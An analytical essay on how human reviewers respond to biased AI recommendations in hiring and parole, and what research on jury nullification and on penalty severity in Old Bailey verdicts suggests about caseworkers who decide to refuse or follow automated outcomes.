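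A single participant also could not easily tell that something was wrong. There were four good candidates for three places, so at least one good candidate had to be rejected. A fair system that picked two of the four at random would pick two men of the same race a third of the time. Each participant saw only one round of severe bias and would have had little reason to suspect it. The injustice lay in the pattern across hundreds of choices, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot judge.

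HCAMag quotes the lead author, Kyra Wilson: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." An exploratory part of the paper gives some support for this. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average when it matched familiar stereotypes (White men for high-status jobs, other men for low-status ones), but by 49 points when it ran against them. These participants may have recognised and resisted the familiar prejudice but not noticed the opposite one.

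Selective adherence would predict the reverse, at least for people who hold the stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues measured participants' beliefs about race and status by asking them and by giving them an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link a group with an idea. Neither measure helped predict whom they chose. A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect them from its influence either. Among people who thought its recommendations poor, severe bias in favour of non-White candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the chance of a White majority by 45 points. People's stated trust in a system is evidently a bad guide to its influence on them.

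Some participants took the association test before they screened résumés. They made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards, but none of the individual comparisons between the two groups was statistically significant, so HCAMag's report that the test reduced bias by 13% is more definite than the evidence allows. The paper also reports no sign that the test made more difference when the AI was biased, so it may have changed how people thought about jobs and race without making them more independent of the machine.

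The data have other weaknesses. Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. Excluding these inattentive choices probably makes the reviewers look more careful than they were, so it's unlikely to have created the main result. The researchers also dropped rounds because of a mistake in how often the simulated AI had recommended each group, leaving 1,526 of 2,300.

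### Why one group resisted and the other followed

The European professionals barely followed their AI, while the American participants followed theirs almost exactly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes two opposing tendencies in earlier research, automation bias and algorithm aversion. People show algorithm aversion when they disregard a system despite clear evidence that it predicts better than they do. Which tendency dominates depends on the type of task and how much of it the system does.

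The warning about discrimination doesn't seem to explain the difference. The Americans didn't get one, but neither did the professionals with the fair AI, who were assured that their system was safe to rely on and followed it no more than the other professionals did. Professional experience may be the explanation. Wilson and colleagues found no effect of hiring experience among their participants, but this is weak evidence because few of them were professional recruiters.

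The candidates themselves probably made more difference. The European pairs varied in age, income, education and interview score, and participants had just written down what they thought of each, so they had their own reasons to depart from the grade. The American candidates were equally good by design, so the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie, and participants could follow it without choosing a worse candidate, as far as they could tell.

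Time may also have played a part. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on decision aids. The Americans had to read five résumés in four minutes, whereas the Europeans compared two short columns in a table. The Europeans had also committed themselves to a view before they saw the AI's, but this may not explain the difference, because physicians who had to do the same in the heart-sound trial were no more accurate overall.

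Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But if the tie-breaking explanation is right, recommendations have the most influence in close cases, where the reviewer has no firm opinion. Reviewers might resist a recommendation to choose someone clearly unqualified, but they would put up very little resistance to a system that consistently favoured one group in close cases, which could do substantial harm over many decisions.

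Reviewers who do spot the bias may rely on the system less. Wilson and colleagues cite a German experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which 260 people assessed German and Turkish candidates with help from a biased system, and relied less on its recommendations when they noticed the bias. But people who notice may differ from people who don't; for instance, they may already be more suspicious of such systems. In the European experiment, everyone was told about the bias and reliance did not drop. Perhaps people are less persuaded by being told in advance that a system discriminates than by noticing it themselves.

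### Showing the bias beside each recommendation

A reviewer might make better use of a warning that appeared with each case and showed which way the system leaned. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans with no special expertise, half of them Black and half White. Participants decided from prisoners' profiles whether to grant parole.

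The profiles came from real criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The researchers copied each criminal history across profiles of Black and White men and women, so that race and sex didn't predict who would reoffend. Participants therefore couldn't use the records in the experiment to justify treating the groups differently.

Everyone made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart, and the order of these three conditions varied. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which racial group, and which facts about the prisoner contributed to the bias. The researchers made up both the recommendations and the charts. Exactly half the recommendations were right, and half the charts showed high bias.

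Daish and colleagues measured fairness by the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and White prisoners. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the AI and the chart. The gap between men and women shrank similarly, from 24 points to 17 and then 11. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. They conclude that the charts made people fairer.

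A simpler explanation is the unequal number of decisions. In the first condition, each participant judged four Black and four White prisoners. Someone who got three right in one group and two in the other had a gap of 25 points because of a single decision. With 16 prisoners in each group, one decision shifts the gap by only about 6 points. The study counted gaps in either direction as unfairness, so chance gaps could not cancel out across participants.

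If people had no bias and were right 60% of the time about everyone, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points in the three conditions. The reported gaps are no larger. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the differing numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but the published gaps shrink across the conditions almost exactly as they would by chance. Comparing the same number of decisions from each condition would be a fairer test. Until someone does that, the study gives little reason to think that the charts reduced bias.

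Its other main finding has a similar problem. The share of parole denials that were correct, meaning the prisoner went on to reoffend, was 45% without AI, 53% with AI and 63% with the chart. These figures are averages of each participant's own percentage. Half the prisoners reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all the denials made without AI must have been correct. The 45% figure is probably low because of participants who denied parole only once or twice, whose percentages vary widely.

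Participants also rated the version with charts as clearly less usable than the other two. When asked about a chart, they correctly said how much bias it showed 65% of the time and which group it harmed 60% of the time. A parole board would presumably get more practice, though it would also have more to read.

Participants agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They may still have used the charts. Someone who used them well might have rejected more of the advice marked as highly biased and accepted more of the rest, leaving overall agreement unchanged. The reported figures combine both kinds of advice, and one would have to separate them to find out whether the charts helped people judge for themselves.

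## What jurors do when they think a conviction would be unjust

The hiring and parole experiments did not tell people what they had to decide. A juror who thinks a conviction would be unjust has a harder choice, because the judge has usually told him that the law requires a guilty verdict if the prosecution proves its case. The caseworker handling the carer's 15p excess is in a similar position, because he knows the rule requires him to confirm the debt, but a juror can disregard the law without being punished.

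### A power that courts rarely mention

Courts cannot punish jurors for their verdicts, a rule established in England by Bushell's Case. In 1670 a London jury acquitted William Penn and another preacher of unlawful assembly, although the court had ordered a guilty verdict. Hannaford-Agor and Hans recount in *Nullification at Work?* (2003) that the court fined the jurors and jailed them until they paid. One of them, Bushell, sued for wrongful imprisonment and won. Prosecutors also cannot charge a defendant again after an acquittal, as Conrad notes in *Jury Nullification as a Defense Strategy* (2022).

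American courts accept that jurors have the power to nullify, which means acquitting a defendant even when the law and evidence support a conviction, but seldom tell them about it. In *Sparf v. United States* (1895), the Supreme Court held that jurors have a duty to take the law from the judge. In *United States v. Dougherty* (1972), which arose from protests against the Vietnam War, the defendants wanted the judge to tell the jury that it could nullify. The appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the judge did not have to.

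Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier (2001) describe the judges' disagreement in *Jury Nullification*. Judge Leventhal, for the majority, thought jurors already knew informally that they could depart from the law, and that telling them officially would encourage them to do it too often. He compared them to drivers, who know they can go a little over the speed limit and would drive even faster if the limit were raised to the speed they actually drive. Judge Bazelon replied that jurors deserved more trust and would not free a defendant who seemed truly dangerous.

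Leventhal was probably wrong about what jurors know. Horowitz and his co-authors cite a survey in which no more than 5% of adults eligible for jury service in New York City knew of the power. In another survey, three-quarters of respondents said they would do what they believed was right whatever the judge told them. Both results could be true if many people intend to follow their conscience but don't know that the law protects them if they do.

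Some judges not only keep quiet about jurors' power to acquit a guilty defendant but tell them that they "must" convict if the prosecution has proved guilt. Diamond, in *When Ethics and Empirics are Entwined*, calls this a lie, because no court can overturn the verdict if jurors acquit anyway. But she worries about the side effects of judges telling jurors about this power, and would prefer to let defence lawyers raise it when they think it will help their client.

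### When a judge can remove a juror

A judge can exclude people who say during jury selection that they won't apply the law. Removing a juror after deliberations begin is harder, as *United States v. Thomas* (1997) shows. In that drug case, one juror voted to acquit and said he would not change his mind. Some of the other jurors thought he opposed the drug laws, and some thought he doubted the evidence. The trial judge removed him, and the remaining eleven convicted most of the defendants.

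The appeals court agreed that a judge may remove a juror who refuses to apply the law. But it overturned the conviction, because the juror might have found the evidence weak. If the record leaves any possibility of that, the juror must stay. The court also pointed out that a large majority in favour of conviction can easily persuade itself that the holdouts are unreasonable.

In *People v. Williams* (2001), a California juror told the judge that it would be wrong to give a man a lifelong criminal record for the misdemeanour of having sex with a minor, and said, "I just feel duty-bound to object." The judge replaced him, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

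The jurors in *Thomas* and *Williams* may have had the same motive, but only the juror in *Williams* admitted it. A juror's protection from removal therefore depends partly on keeping his reasons to himself. *Jury Nullification: Don't Ask, Don't Tell?* argues that this secrecy damages trust between judges and juries, since the judge conceals the power to nullify and jurors have to conceal their intention to use it.

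### Four reasons for acquitting a guilty defendant

Hannaford-Agor and Hans use a typology by the law professor Darryl Brown, who distinguishes four kinds of nullification:

- Jurors think the law itself is unjust. Before and during the American Civil War, for example, Northern juries acquitted abolitionists charged under the Fugitive Slave Act.
- Jurors accept the law but think it would be unjust to apply it in this case, perhaps because the punishment is out of proportion to the offence.
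- The police or prosecutors have behaved so badly that jurors think the state does not deserve a conviction.
- Jurors are prejudiced in favour of the defendant or against the prosecution.

Brown considers only acquittals from prejudice to be contrary to the rule of law.

A caseworker who cancelled the 15p carer's debt out of prejudice would be showing favouritism, but any of the other motives would make the cancellation a refusal. He might think, for example, that the department had lost its right to the money by letting the debt build up when it already had her pay data.

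The law professor Paul Butler has argued that Black jurors should acquit Black defendants charged with nonviolent crimes, as a protest against sentencing policies that fall disproportionately on minorities. Such acquittals are hard to classify because the jurors would be objecting to injustice but choosing whom to spare partly by race. The same difficulty would arise if an official cancelled debts only for a group he thought the system mistreated.

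### What happens when the judge tells them

In 1985 the psychologist Irwin Horowitz published an experiment on what juries do when a judge tells them they have the power to acquit despite the evidence. Each of 45 six-person juries heard one of three trials and then deliberated. The defendants were a robber who had killed a grocer, a drunk driver who had killed a pedestrian, and a nurse who had hastened the death of a terminally ill cancer patient to end the patient's suffering. The evidence of guilt was strong in all three trials.

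Some juries heard standard instructions that did not mention nullification. Others heard Maryland's official wording, which said the judge's statements about the law were "not binding upon you". A third group was told much more explicitly that they had the final authority to decide whether to apply the law, that they should consider the community's feelings and their own conscience, and that nothing barred them from acquitting if a conviction would be unjust.

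Juries that heard the explicit version were more likely to acquit the nurse. They treated the robber no differently, and they were harsher on the drunk driver. They also spent less of their deliberations on the evidence and more on personal experience. The Maryland wording had no effect on verdicts.

The result for the drunk driver is surprising because the instruction mentioned acquittal but did not permit jurors to convict on weaker grounds. Diamond suggests that the instruction released jurors from their usual sense of legal obligation. Its wording may have contributed, since people who are told that they have the final say over whether to apply the law, and that they should consider the community's feelings, could reasonably take this as permission to be severe.

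The experiment used three cases and three instructions, and only five juries heard each combination. The result for the robber is therefore weak evidence that an explicit instruction wouldn't lead to acquittals in ordinary murder cases. Even if the instruction led one in five such juries to acquit, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five convicted.

In *Jury Nullification*, Horowitz (1988) followed this up with a study of 144 six-person juries. He kept the drunk-driving and mercy-killing cases and replaced the murder case with a weapons charge. This time the defence lawyer sometimes asked the jury to nullify, and the prosecutor sometimes responded by reminding jurors of their duty to follow the law.

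The information made juries more lenient towards the sympathetic defendants and harsher towards the drunk driver, whether it came from the judge or the defence lawyer. The lawyer's plea had a smaller effect than the judge's instruction, and the prosecutor's reminder weakened the effect. Juries that nullified also seemed to use the defendant's intentions and the outcome of the case to decide how much weight to give the evidence.

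The weapons charge came from a real trial in Wisconsin, which American public television broadcast in 1986. Leroy Reed, a man with a mental disability, had a gun, which his parole forbade. The judge allowed Reed's lawyer to argue for nullification. The jurors debated at length whether they could acquit a man who had plainly broken the law, and eventually they all agreed to. Diamond describes how hard the last juror found it to set the rule aside, even though he had heard openly that acquittal was possible and the case troubled everyone in the room.

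Later experiments have mostly used mercy killings. *Juror Decision Making and Euthanasia* (Scott, Bell and colleagues, 2022) reviews one by Meissner and colleagues in which mild and explicit nullification instructions reduced guilty verdicts by about the same amount. This conflicts with Horowitz's finding that mild wording had no effect. In Scott and colleagues' own experiment, acquittals were most common when jurors heard a nullification instruction and the defendant had killed their spouse by lethal injection. The method of killing and the defendant's relationship to the person killed both affected verdicts.

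### The fear of chaos

Leventhal feared that the instruction would encourage jurors to act on their prejudices as well as their conscience. Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr (1999), in *Informing Jurors of Their Nullification Power*, tested this in four experiments. In three of them, the defendant was a doctor who had given a patient blood without screening it for HIV. A tornado had cut off the hospital, no screened blood was left, and the patient would have died without a transfusion. The patient later died of AIDS. The researchers varied facts that should have had no bearing on guilt, such as the doctor's sex, nationality and professional rank. The fourth experiment used an ordinary assault outside a bar, and the defendant had either a Hispanic or an Anglo name.

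Jurors showed several prejudices whichever instructions they heard. They were harsher on a female doctor than on a male one, on a junior doctor than on the hospital's medical director, and on the Hispanic defendant than on the Anglo one. The nullification instruction made them more lenient towards the doctor but had no effect in the assault case. It significantly increased only the bias against the junior doctor, and only among people who decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury.

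This is somewhat reassuring, but a moderate increase in bias could have gone undetected. Testing whether the instruction increased a bias required comparing the size of the bias in two groups, and that comparison is about twice as uncertain as an estimate of the average bias across everyone. Diamond adds that none of the experiments compared Black and White defendants, and that discrimination between them is the most common form.

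Emotion was more of a problem. In *Chaos in The Courtroom Reconsidered*, Horowitz, Kerr and colleagues (2006) gave mock jurors an online trial about either a mercy killing or a murder for profit, and varied how likeable the victim was. The victim's character affected verdicts only in the mercy killing case, and only when jurors had heard a nullification instruction, which gave them permission to follow their conscience. The instruction seems to have allowed feelings unrelated to the law's fairness to influence verdicts. The researchers called this the strongest support so far for the chaos theory.

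*Jury Nullification Instructions as Amplifiers of Bias* (2011) tested whether the bias could be removed by also warning some jurors not to confuse their feelings about an unfair law with feelings aroused by irrelevant information. The warning did not remove the bias, but the bias was now in the opposite direction. When the victim was unsympathetic, jurors with nullification instructions had been more likely to acquit in 2006, but they were more likely to convict in the new experiment.

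One could explain either result after the fact. People may care less about the death of an unpleasant person, or they may suspect the killer of worse motives. But if two similar studies can find opposite effects, at least one result may be a fluke. If both are real, the effect is hard to predict, and a court or agency could not easily correct for it. Horowitz (2008), in another article called *Jury Nullification*, concluded that most research still showed jurors using the power carefully, but that the findings on emotion gave some support to the fear of chaos.

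In *When jurors' moral judgments result in jury nullification* (Peter-Hagene and Ratliff, 2020), mock jurors read about a doctor who had killed a terminally ill patient at the patient's request. Jurors who approved of euthanasia tended to feel outrage at the law, and that outrage was linked to acquittal whether or not they had heard a nullification instruction. Opponents of euthanasia tended to feel outrage at the doctor. The instruction made jurors rely more on their outrage at the doctor, which strengthened the link between their views on euthanasia and their verdicts.

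So people who are angry enough at a rule may refuse to apply it even without permission, while permission may have more influence on how much they let their opinion of the defendant count. The experiment randomly assigned jurors' instructions but not their outrage, so some jurors may have chosen a verdict first and then reported feelings that justified it.

### Changing the facts to fit the outcome

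Jurors can also avoid an unjust result without openly rejecting the law. A 2001 review by Horowitz and colleagues describes a civil case that Sommer and colleagues gave to mock juries. A man sued a car manufacturer after a defective fuel filter caused an explosion that killed his wife. But the manufacturer had recalled the car and had repeatedly tried and failed to get the part replaced.

Some juries were told to reduce the damages by the man's share of the blame, which they put at 40% on average. Others were told to award him nothing if he was at all to blame, a rule that people in a separate sample considered less fair. These juries put his share at 26%, and 45% of them found him entirely blameless, which no jury did under the first rule. More than half of the rest found him partly to blame but awarded him damages, contrary to their instructions.

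The facts were the same, so the rule affected what jurors were willing to find. The juries that declared the man blameless focused on evidence for this and ignored evidence against it. They may well have believed their finding. In almost all of these juries, one member had said aloud that the rule was unfair.

A caseworker who is generous about a carer's expenses may likewise believe he is only applying the rules. Sommer and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate experiment with people who decided alone, so it does not require a group.

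### What happened in 372 felony trials

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison. Hannaford-Agor and Hans examined real jurors, using a National Center for State Courts study of 372 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Its main purpose was to explain hung juries, which cannot agree on a verdict. Judges, lawyers and jurors filled in questionnaires, and about 80% of jurors responded.

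Jurors rated several statements from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant fairer, more worried or, in the last question, harsher. The researchers did not ask jurors whether they had nullified, because an admission could have given someone grounds for an appeal and jurors who had done it might not have told the truth.

| Question | Juries that mostly convicted | Juries that mostly acquitted | Juries that hung on any charge |
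|---|---|---|---|
| How fair was the law? | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| How fair was the legally correct outcome? | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| How worried were you about the consequences of a conviction for the defendant? | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Were those consequences too lenient or too harsh? | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Juries that acquitted or hung rated the law as less fair than juries that convicted did, but their ratings were still well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Fairness ratings also helped to predict both acquittals and hung juries after the researchers allowed for the strength of the evidence and other factors.

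The juries that convicted were slightly more worried about the consequences for the defendant, so these answers don't suggest that juries acquitted simply out of mercy. Perhaps jurors who had just acquitted someone saw little left to worry about. If the verdict affected those answers, it could have affected the answers about fairness too. For example, a juror who acquitted because the police seemed unreliable might come to see the whole prosecution as unfair.

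Hannaford-Agor and Hans looked for trials in which the evidence was strong, the jury did not convict and jurors gave the law a low rating for fairness. In 53 trials, the juries said the evidence strongly favoured the prosecution. They acquitted on most charges in four of these, and in two of those four they gave the law a low rating for fairness. Neither is a clear case of nullification. One was a drugs trial in which jurors did not find the police very believable, and the defendant still went to prison on another charge. The other was a sexual assault trial in which the judge thought the evidence favoured the defence.

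Judges considered the prosecution's evidence strong in 126 trials. In 30 of these, the jury hung or acquitted on most charges. Seven of the 30 juries gave the law a low fairness rating, but jurors in all seven also thought the evidence was more ambiguous than the judge did.

That makes nine possible cases out of 372, or about 2%. This figure could be too high, because weak evidence may explain all nine. It could also be too low, for two reasons. As the mock civil juries showed, people who dislike a rule may come to see the facts differently, and jurors who did so would not have described the prosecution's evidence as strong. Averages can also hide a single dissenter, who could have prevented a verdict. If eleven jurors rated the law 6 and one rated it 1, the jury's average would be about 5.6, close to the overall average of 5.7.

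When the researchers looked more closely at the 46 trials with hung juries, they found more signs of dissent. Concerns about fairness played some part in 12 of the trials. They were the only cause of the deadlock in three and the main cause among several in another four.

Hannaford-Agor and Hans conclude that nullification is unlikely to be the main factor in the large majority of cases. They think it more likely that jurors' sense of fairness affects how they interpret the evidence. If so, even the jurors may be unable to say whether they acquitted because they doubted the defendant's guilt or because they thought a conviction would be unjust.

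Most of the jurors thought the law was fair, so few may have had to decide whether to refuse a conviction they thought unjust. The low rate of nullification therefore does not mean that jurors are unwilling to refuse. Measuring willingness would require knowing how many jurors thought a conviction unjust and voted for it anyway, and the study did not include that question.

### A reviewer working alone

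People bend facts to avoid a result they think unfair, and this is the finding that most plausibly carries over to reviewers of automated recommendations, because individuals did it as well as juries. How far a reviewer can do this depends on the case. A reviewer can interpret a claim for work expenses generously, but has very little room to do so with a payroll figure from the tax authority.

Permission probably matters too, but a line in a staff manual saying that reviewers may override the system might have as little effect as Maryland's wording did in 1985. Even a clear statement could lose its effect if managers then remind staff to follow the rules, as the prosecutors did in Horowitz's second experiment. If an agency strongly encourages reviewers to override the system, some will probably become harsher towards claimants they dislike.

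The experiments probably overstate how often reviewers would want to refuse. Jurors heard about a nurse trying to relieve suffering and a doctor cut off by a tornado. A caseworker who sees only dates and amounts has less reason to sympathise. He could learn more by phoning the claimant, but her manner might influence him as much as her circumstances.

Working alone makes refusal easier because a reviewer doesn't need to persuade anyone else, whereas a lone juror who wants to acquit can usually achieve only a hung jury. In an Arizona trial that CBS filmed in 1997, one juror favoured acquittal partly because the law seemed unfair. The jury hung, and a second jury convicted the defendant. But working alone also makes refusal harder, because the reviewer has no colleague to say that the rule is unfair, as someone did in nearly all the civil juries that found the husband blameless.

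Having several overseers decide together would not reliably remove prejudice. According to the 2001 review, deliberation tends to strengthen the biases that individual jurors bring, unless nearly everyone already favours the same verdict. One exception is the effect of the doctor's rank, which the instruction increased only among people deciding alone.

A juror can keep his reasons secret, but an employer can require a reviewer to record his reasons and can question him about them. If the reviewer writes that the earnings limit is unjust, he has disclosed his objection, as the juror in *Williams* did, and his manager can give the case to someone else. The reviewer therefore has a motive to describe a refusal as a correction.

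A caseworker also has to think about later cases, whereas a jury that acquits a nurse does not have to decide what to do about other nurses. If he cancels one carer's debt because she was only 15p over the earnings limit, he will eventually get a similar case. If he charges that carer, he treats two people differently for the same thing. If he spares everyone like her, he has in effect changed the limit for every claimant whose file reaches him.

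## How the punishment and the direction of a decision affect refusals

People's willingness to refuse an outcome may depend on how severe it is. The carer who earned 15p too much would have a weaker complaint if the rule had cost her £5 instead of more than £2,000, and a caseworker applying the same limit to the same payslips would probably object only to the larger debt. Willingness may also depend on whether refusing would make the outcome more lenient or harsher, since an overseer can think an outcome unjustly lenient as well as unjustly harsh.

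### Severe penalties in mock trials

Jurors are generally supposed to decide whether a defendant is guilty without considering the sentence. In an experiment the psychologist Norbert Kerr published in 1978, mock jurors convicted less often when the penalty was more severe, apparently because they wanted stronger proof before convicting.

Later experiments did not always find the same effect. In *Severity of Penalty, Seriousness of the Charge, and Mock Jurors' Verdicts*, Freedman, Krismer and colleagues (1994) ran four experiments with penalties from a few years in prison to life and found no sign that severe penalties made people less likely to vote guilty. Participants seemed to understand both the charges and the penalties, so confusion probably doesn't explain the result.

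Refusals may depend on who controls the punishment. Kaplan and Krupa (1986), in *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts*, tested 215 students and varied the penalty, the strength of the evidence and who chose the punishment. As the title indicates, severe penalties could reduce guilty verdicts when someone else controlled them. Plausibly, this is because jurors who set the sentence can convict and then be lenient, while jurors who leave it to a judge can prevent a harsh sentence only by acquitting. A caseworker who confirms a debt is usually like a juror who doesn't set the sentence, because the rules fix the amount.

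Real trials would be more convincing than mock ones, because mock jurors risk nothing by convicting. But more serious crimes usually carry harsher punishments, so if juries convict fewer people of murder than of theft, the reason could be the punishment or something else about murder cases, such as the evidence. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where the punishment for the same crime changes.

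### What London juries did when Parliament ended the death penalty

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, found two such changes in the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1772 and 1871.

In the early 1800s English law had more than 200 capital offences, some of them petty thefts. Parliament abolished the death penalty for shoplifting in 1820, animal theft in 1832, housebreaking in 1833, burglary and robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841. Judges at first mostly replaced it with transportation to a penal colony in Australia. Jurors did not choose the sentence, but after each change they could expect a milder one.

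These juries worked more like caseworkers than modern juries do. In an interview on Probable Causation's *Episode 31* (2020), Randi Hjalmarsson explains that the same jurors sat for one to three weeks and tried case after case. By some accounts, the average trial lasted about eight minutes. For part of the period, the jurors had no separate room and huddled in court to agree on a verdict.

Because Parliament changed the penalties at different times, Bindler and Hjalmarsson could use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that convictions for housebreaking rose by 10 percentage points after 1833, while convictions for offences whose penalty had not changed rose by 3 points. The 3 points would reflect whatever else was changing in London's courts, and the method would attribute the other 7 to the milder penalty. The real analysis covered about 105,000 trials for 25 types of offence.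 On average, abolition had these effects:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conviction on any charge | +7.6 |
| Conviction on the original charge | +15.9 |
| Conviction on a lesser charge, among those found guilty | −15.3 |
| Jury's recommendation of mercy, among those found guilty | −6.0 |

The increase in convictions on any charge is the least certain of these results. Bindler and Hjalmarsson ran a strict test that allows for the small number of offence types and found an 11% probability of a change that large if abolition had no effect. The increase in convictions on the original charge easily passed the same test.

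The effect differed by type of crime. For violent and sexual offences, abolition raised the chance of a conviction by 37%, or about 22 percentage points. (American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) gives 22 points as the effect for all crimes, but that figure seems to apply only to violent and sexual offences.) For property crimes, the chance of conviction on any charge hardly changed, but the chance of conviction on the original charge rose by 21%.

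Hjalmarsson's explanation is that jurors avoided death sentences by whatever means the law gave them. Whether a theft was a capital crime often depended on the value of the goods. If the threshold was five shillings, a jury could spare a thief by finding that he had stolen less than that. Most violent crimes had no equivalent lesser charge, so a jury could spare the defendant only by acquitting him.

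The other change came in 1776, when the American Revolution stopped Britain from transporting convicts to America. Until then, about three-quarters of sentences had been for transportation. Courts turned to prison for non-capital offences, which Bindler and Hjalmarsson assume was the milder punishment. The conviction rate for these offences rose by about 5 percentage points. It fell again when transportation resumed, this time to Australia, but chance could explain that fall. Nearly every non-capital offence had carried transportation, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the war may have changed the courts in other ways.

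### Changes in who came to trial

A change in the mix of cases reaching the court probably doesn't explain the rise in conviction rates. If victims had been reluctant to prosecute when a conviction might mean death, they would have brought mainly their strongest cases. Abolishing the death penalty would then have brought in weaker cases and lowered the conviction rate. A change in pleading is also an unlikely explanation, because guilty pleas were rare.

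Bindler and Hjalmarsson looked for a change in the number of trials. Their estimates ranged from 33 fewer to 37 more cases a year for each offence, depending on how they allowed for existing trends, so the number may have risen or fallen. They also searched the trial reports for words such as "evidence", "police" and "witness", which might indicate stronger cases. These words did not become more common after abolition, and may have become rarer.

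Word counts are a crude measure of evidence. In 15% of a sample of 301 courtroom passages containing the word "evidence", the speaker was saying there wasn't any. The counts would also miss changes in what witnesses were willing to say. A shopkeeper who did not want to see a boy hanged might have been vague about who took the cloth, but more definite once the penalty was only transportation. Some of the refusals would then have come from witnesses rather than jurors. But witnesses' reluctance would not easily explain why juries found so many thieves guilty of lesser charges.

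### Mercy or a demand for stronger proof

A jury that convicts less often when the penalty is severe may still not be refusing anything, in the sense of rejecting an outcome it thinks unjust. It may just want to be more certain. Decision theory gives a simple version of this. A juror who wants to minimise expected harm should convict when the probability of guilt is greater than

harm of convicting an innocent person ÷ (harm of convicting an innocent person + harm of acquitting a guilty one)

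If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a juror should be at least 90% sure of guilt before convicting. If a milder punishment makes it only four times as bad, 80% is enough. A juror who is 85% sure would therefore acquit under the harsher punishment and convict under the milder one, even though he might think both punishments fair for someone who was certainly guilty.

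A juror who thinks hanging is unjust even for the guilty, by contrast, sees no harm in acquitting a guilty thief who would otherwise hang. The second figure in the formula falls to zero, so the threshold rises to 100% and no evidence will persuade him to convict.

Either kind of juror could have produced the acquittals for violent crimes, but the theft verdicts help tell them apart. A jury that convicted a defendant of stealing goods worth slightly less than the threshold evidently thought he was the thief, since it should have acquitted him if it doubted that. Jurors could honestly have doubted the value of the goods, but they would have had no reason to doubt it less once the death penalty was gone. Recommendations of mercy also became rarer, which suggests that juries had made some of them because of the punishment.

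On these averages, juries convicted about 16 more of every 100 defendants as charged after abolition. Previously, roughly eight of those 16 would have been convicted of a lesser charge and eight acquitted. Many of the lesser convictions were probably refusals that the jury presented as findings of fact, much as mock civil juries understated a widower's share of the blame to get him compensation. The acquittals include both refusals and doubts about guilt, in unknown proportions.

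For violent crimes, abolishing the death penalty increased the chance of a conviction by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men, so juries had apparently been more willing to spare women than men from execution.

Officials also avoid imposing severe penalties. Hjalmarsson cites research by David Bjerk on American "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders. Prosecutors were almost twice as likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanour charge when one of these laws would otherwise have applied. Like the Old Bailey juries, they could not change the penalty for the original offence, so they chose a lesser one.

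It is less clear how modern jurors respond to ordinary sentences. In the 372 felony trials from the previous section, juries that convicted and juries that acquitted gave similar average ratings of how harsh the consequences would be. But Waters and Hans report in *A Jury of One* that individual jurors in these trials were more willing to vote not guilty if they thought the consequences were harsh. Both findings can be true, because one reluctant juror may not change the verdict. Perhaps jurors respond strongly only when a penalty seems far out of proportion, which would also fit Freedman and colleagues' failure to find an effect.

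### When judges and juries disagree

Jurors also differ from professional decision-makers in the direction of their disagreements. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges what verdicts they would have given in jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated this with felony trials from the National Center for State Courts study. Both studies counted half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

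| | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–2001 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both for conviction | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both for acquittal | 14% | 13% |
| Judge for conviction, jury for acquittal | 19% | 19% |
| Judge for acquittal, jury for conviction | 3% | 6% |

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was more lenient about six times out of seven in the 1950s and three times out of four in the later trials. Kalven and Zeisel thought that uncertainty in close cases "liberated" jurors from the law and let them act on other values (Farrell and Givelber, 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*).

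The later study supports part of this. Where judges rated the evidence as middling, juries acquitted in 35 trials in which the judge would have convicted, and convicted in 10 in which the judge would have acquitted. But juries were not always more lenient than judges. In all five disagreements where judges thought the evidence weak, the jury convicted someone the judge would have acquitted.

Eisenberg and colleagues also had the jurors' own ratings of the evidence. Jurors considered the case for conviction strong in 97 trials and acquitted in only two of them, so open nullification appears to have been rare. The simplest explanation is that juries require more proof than judges do, but the figures do not rule out a subtler form of refusal, in which jurors who dislike the likely outcome come to see the evidence as weaker.

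The judges' verdicts were hypothetical, and a judge might convict more readily on a questionnaire than in court. The pattern also varied by city. In Washington, DC, juries acquitted in 25 trials where the judge would have convicted, and convicted in two where the judge would have acquitted. In Phoenix the figures were three and six, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Four jurors against eight

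Part of the juries' leniency may arise during deliberation. Suppose that 12-person juries convict 80% of the time when they begin with eight votes for conviction and four for acquittal, and acquit 84% of the time when the split is reversed. A minority of four then prevents the majority's verdict in 20% of juries when it favours acquittal, but in only 16% when it favours conviction. This advantage for the side that favours acquittal is called the leniency asymmetry.

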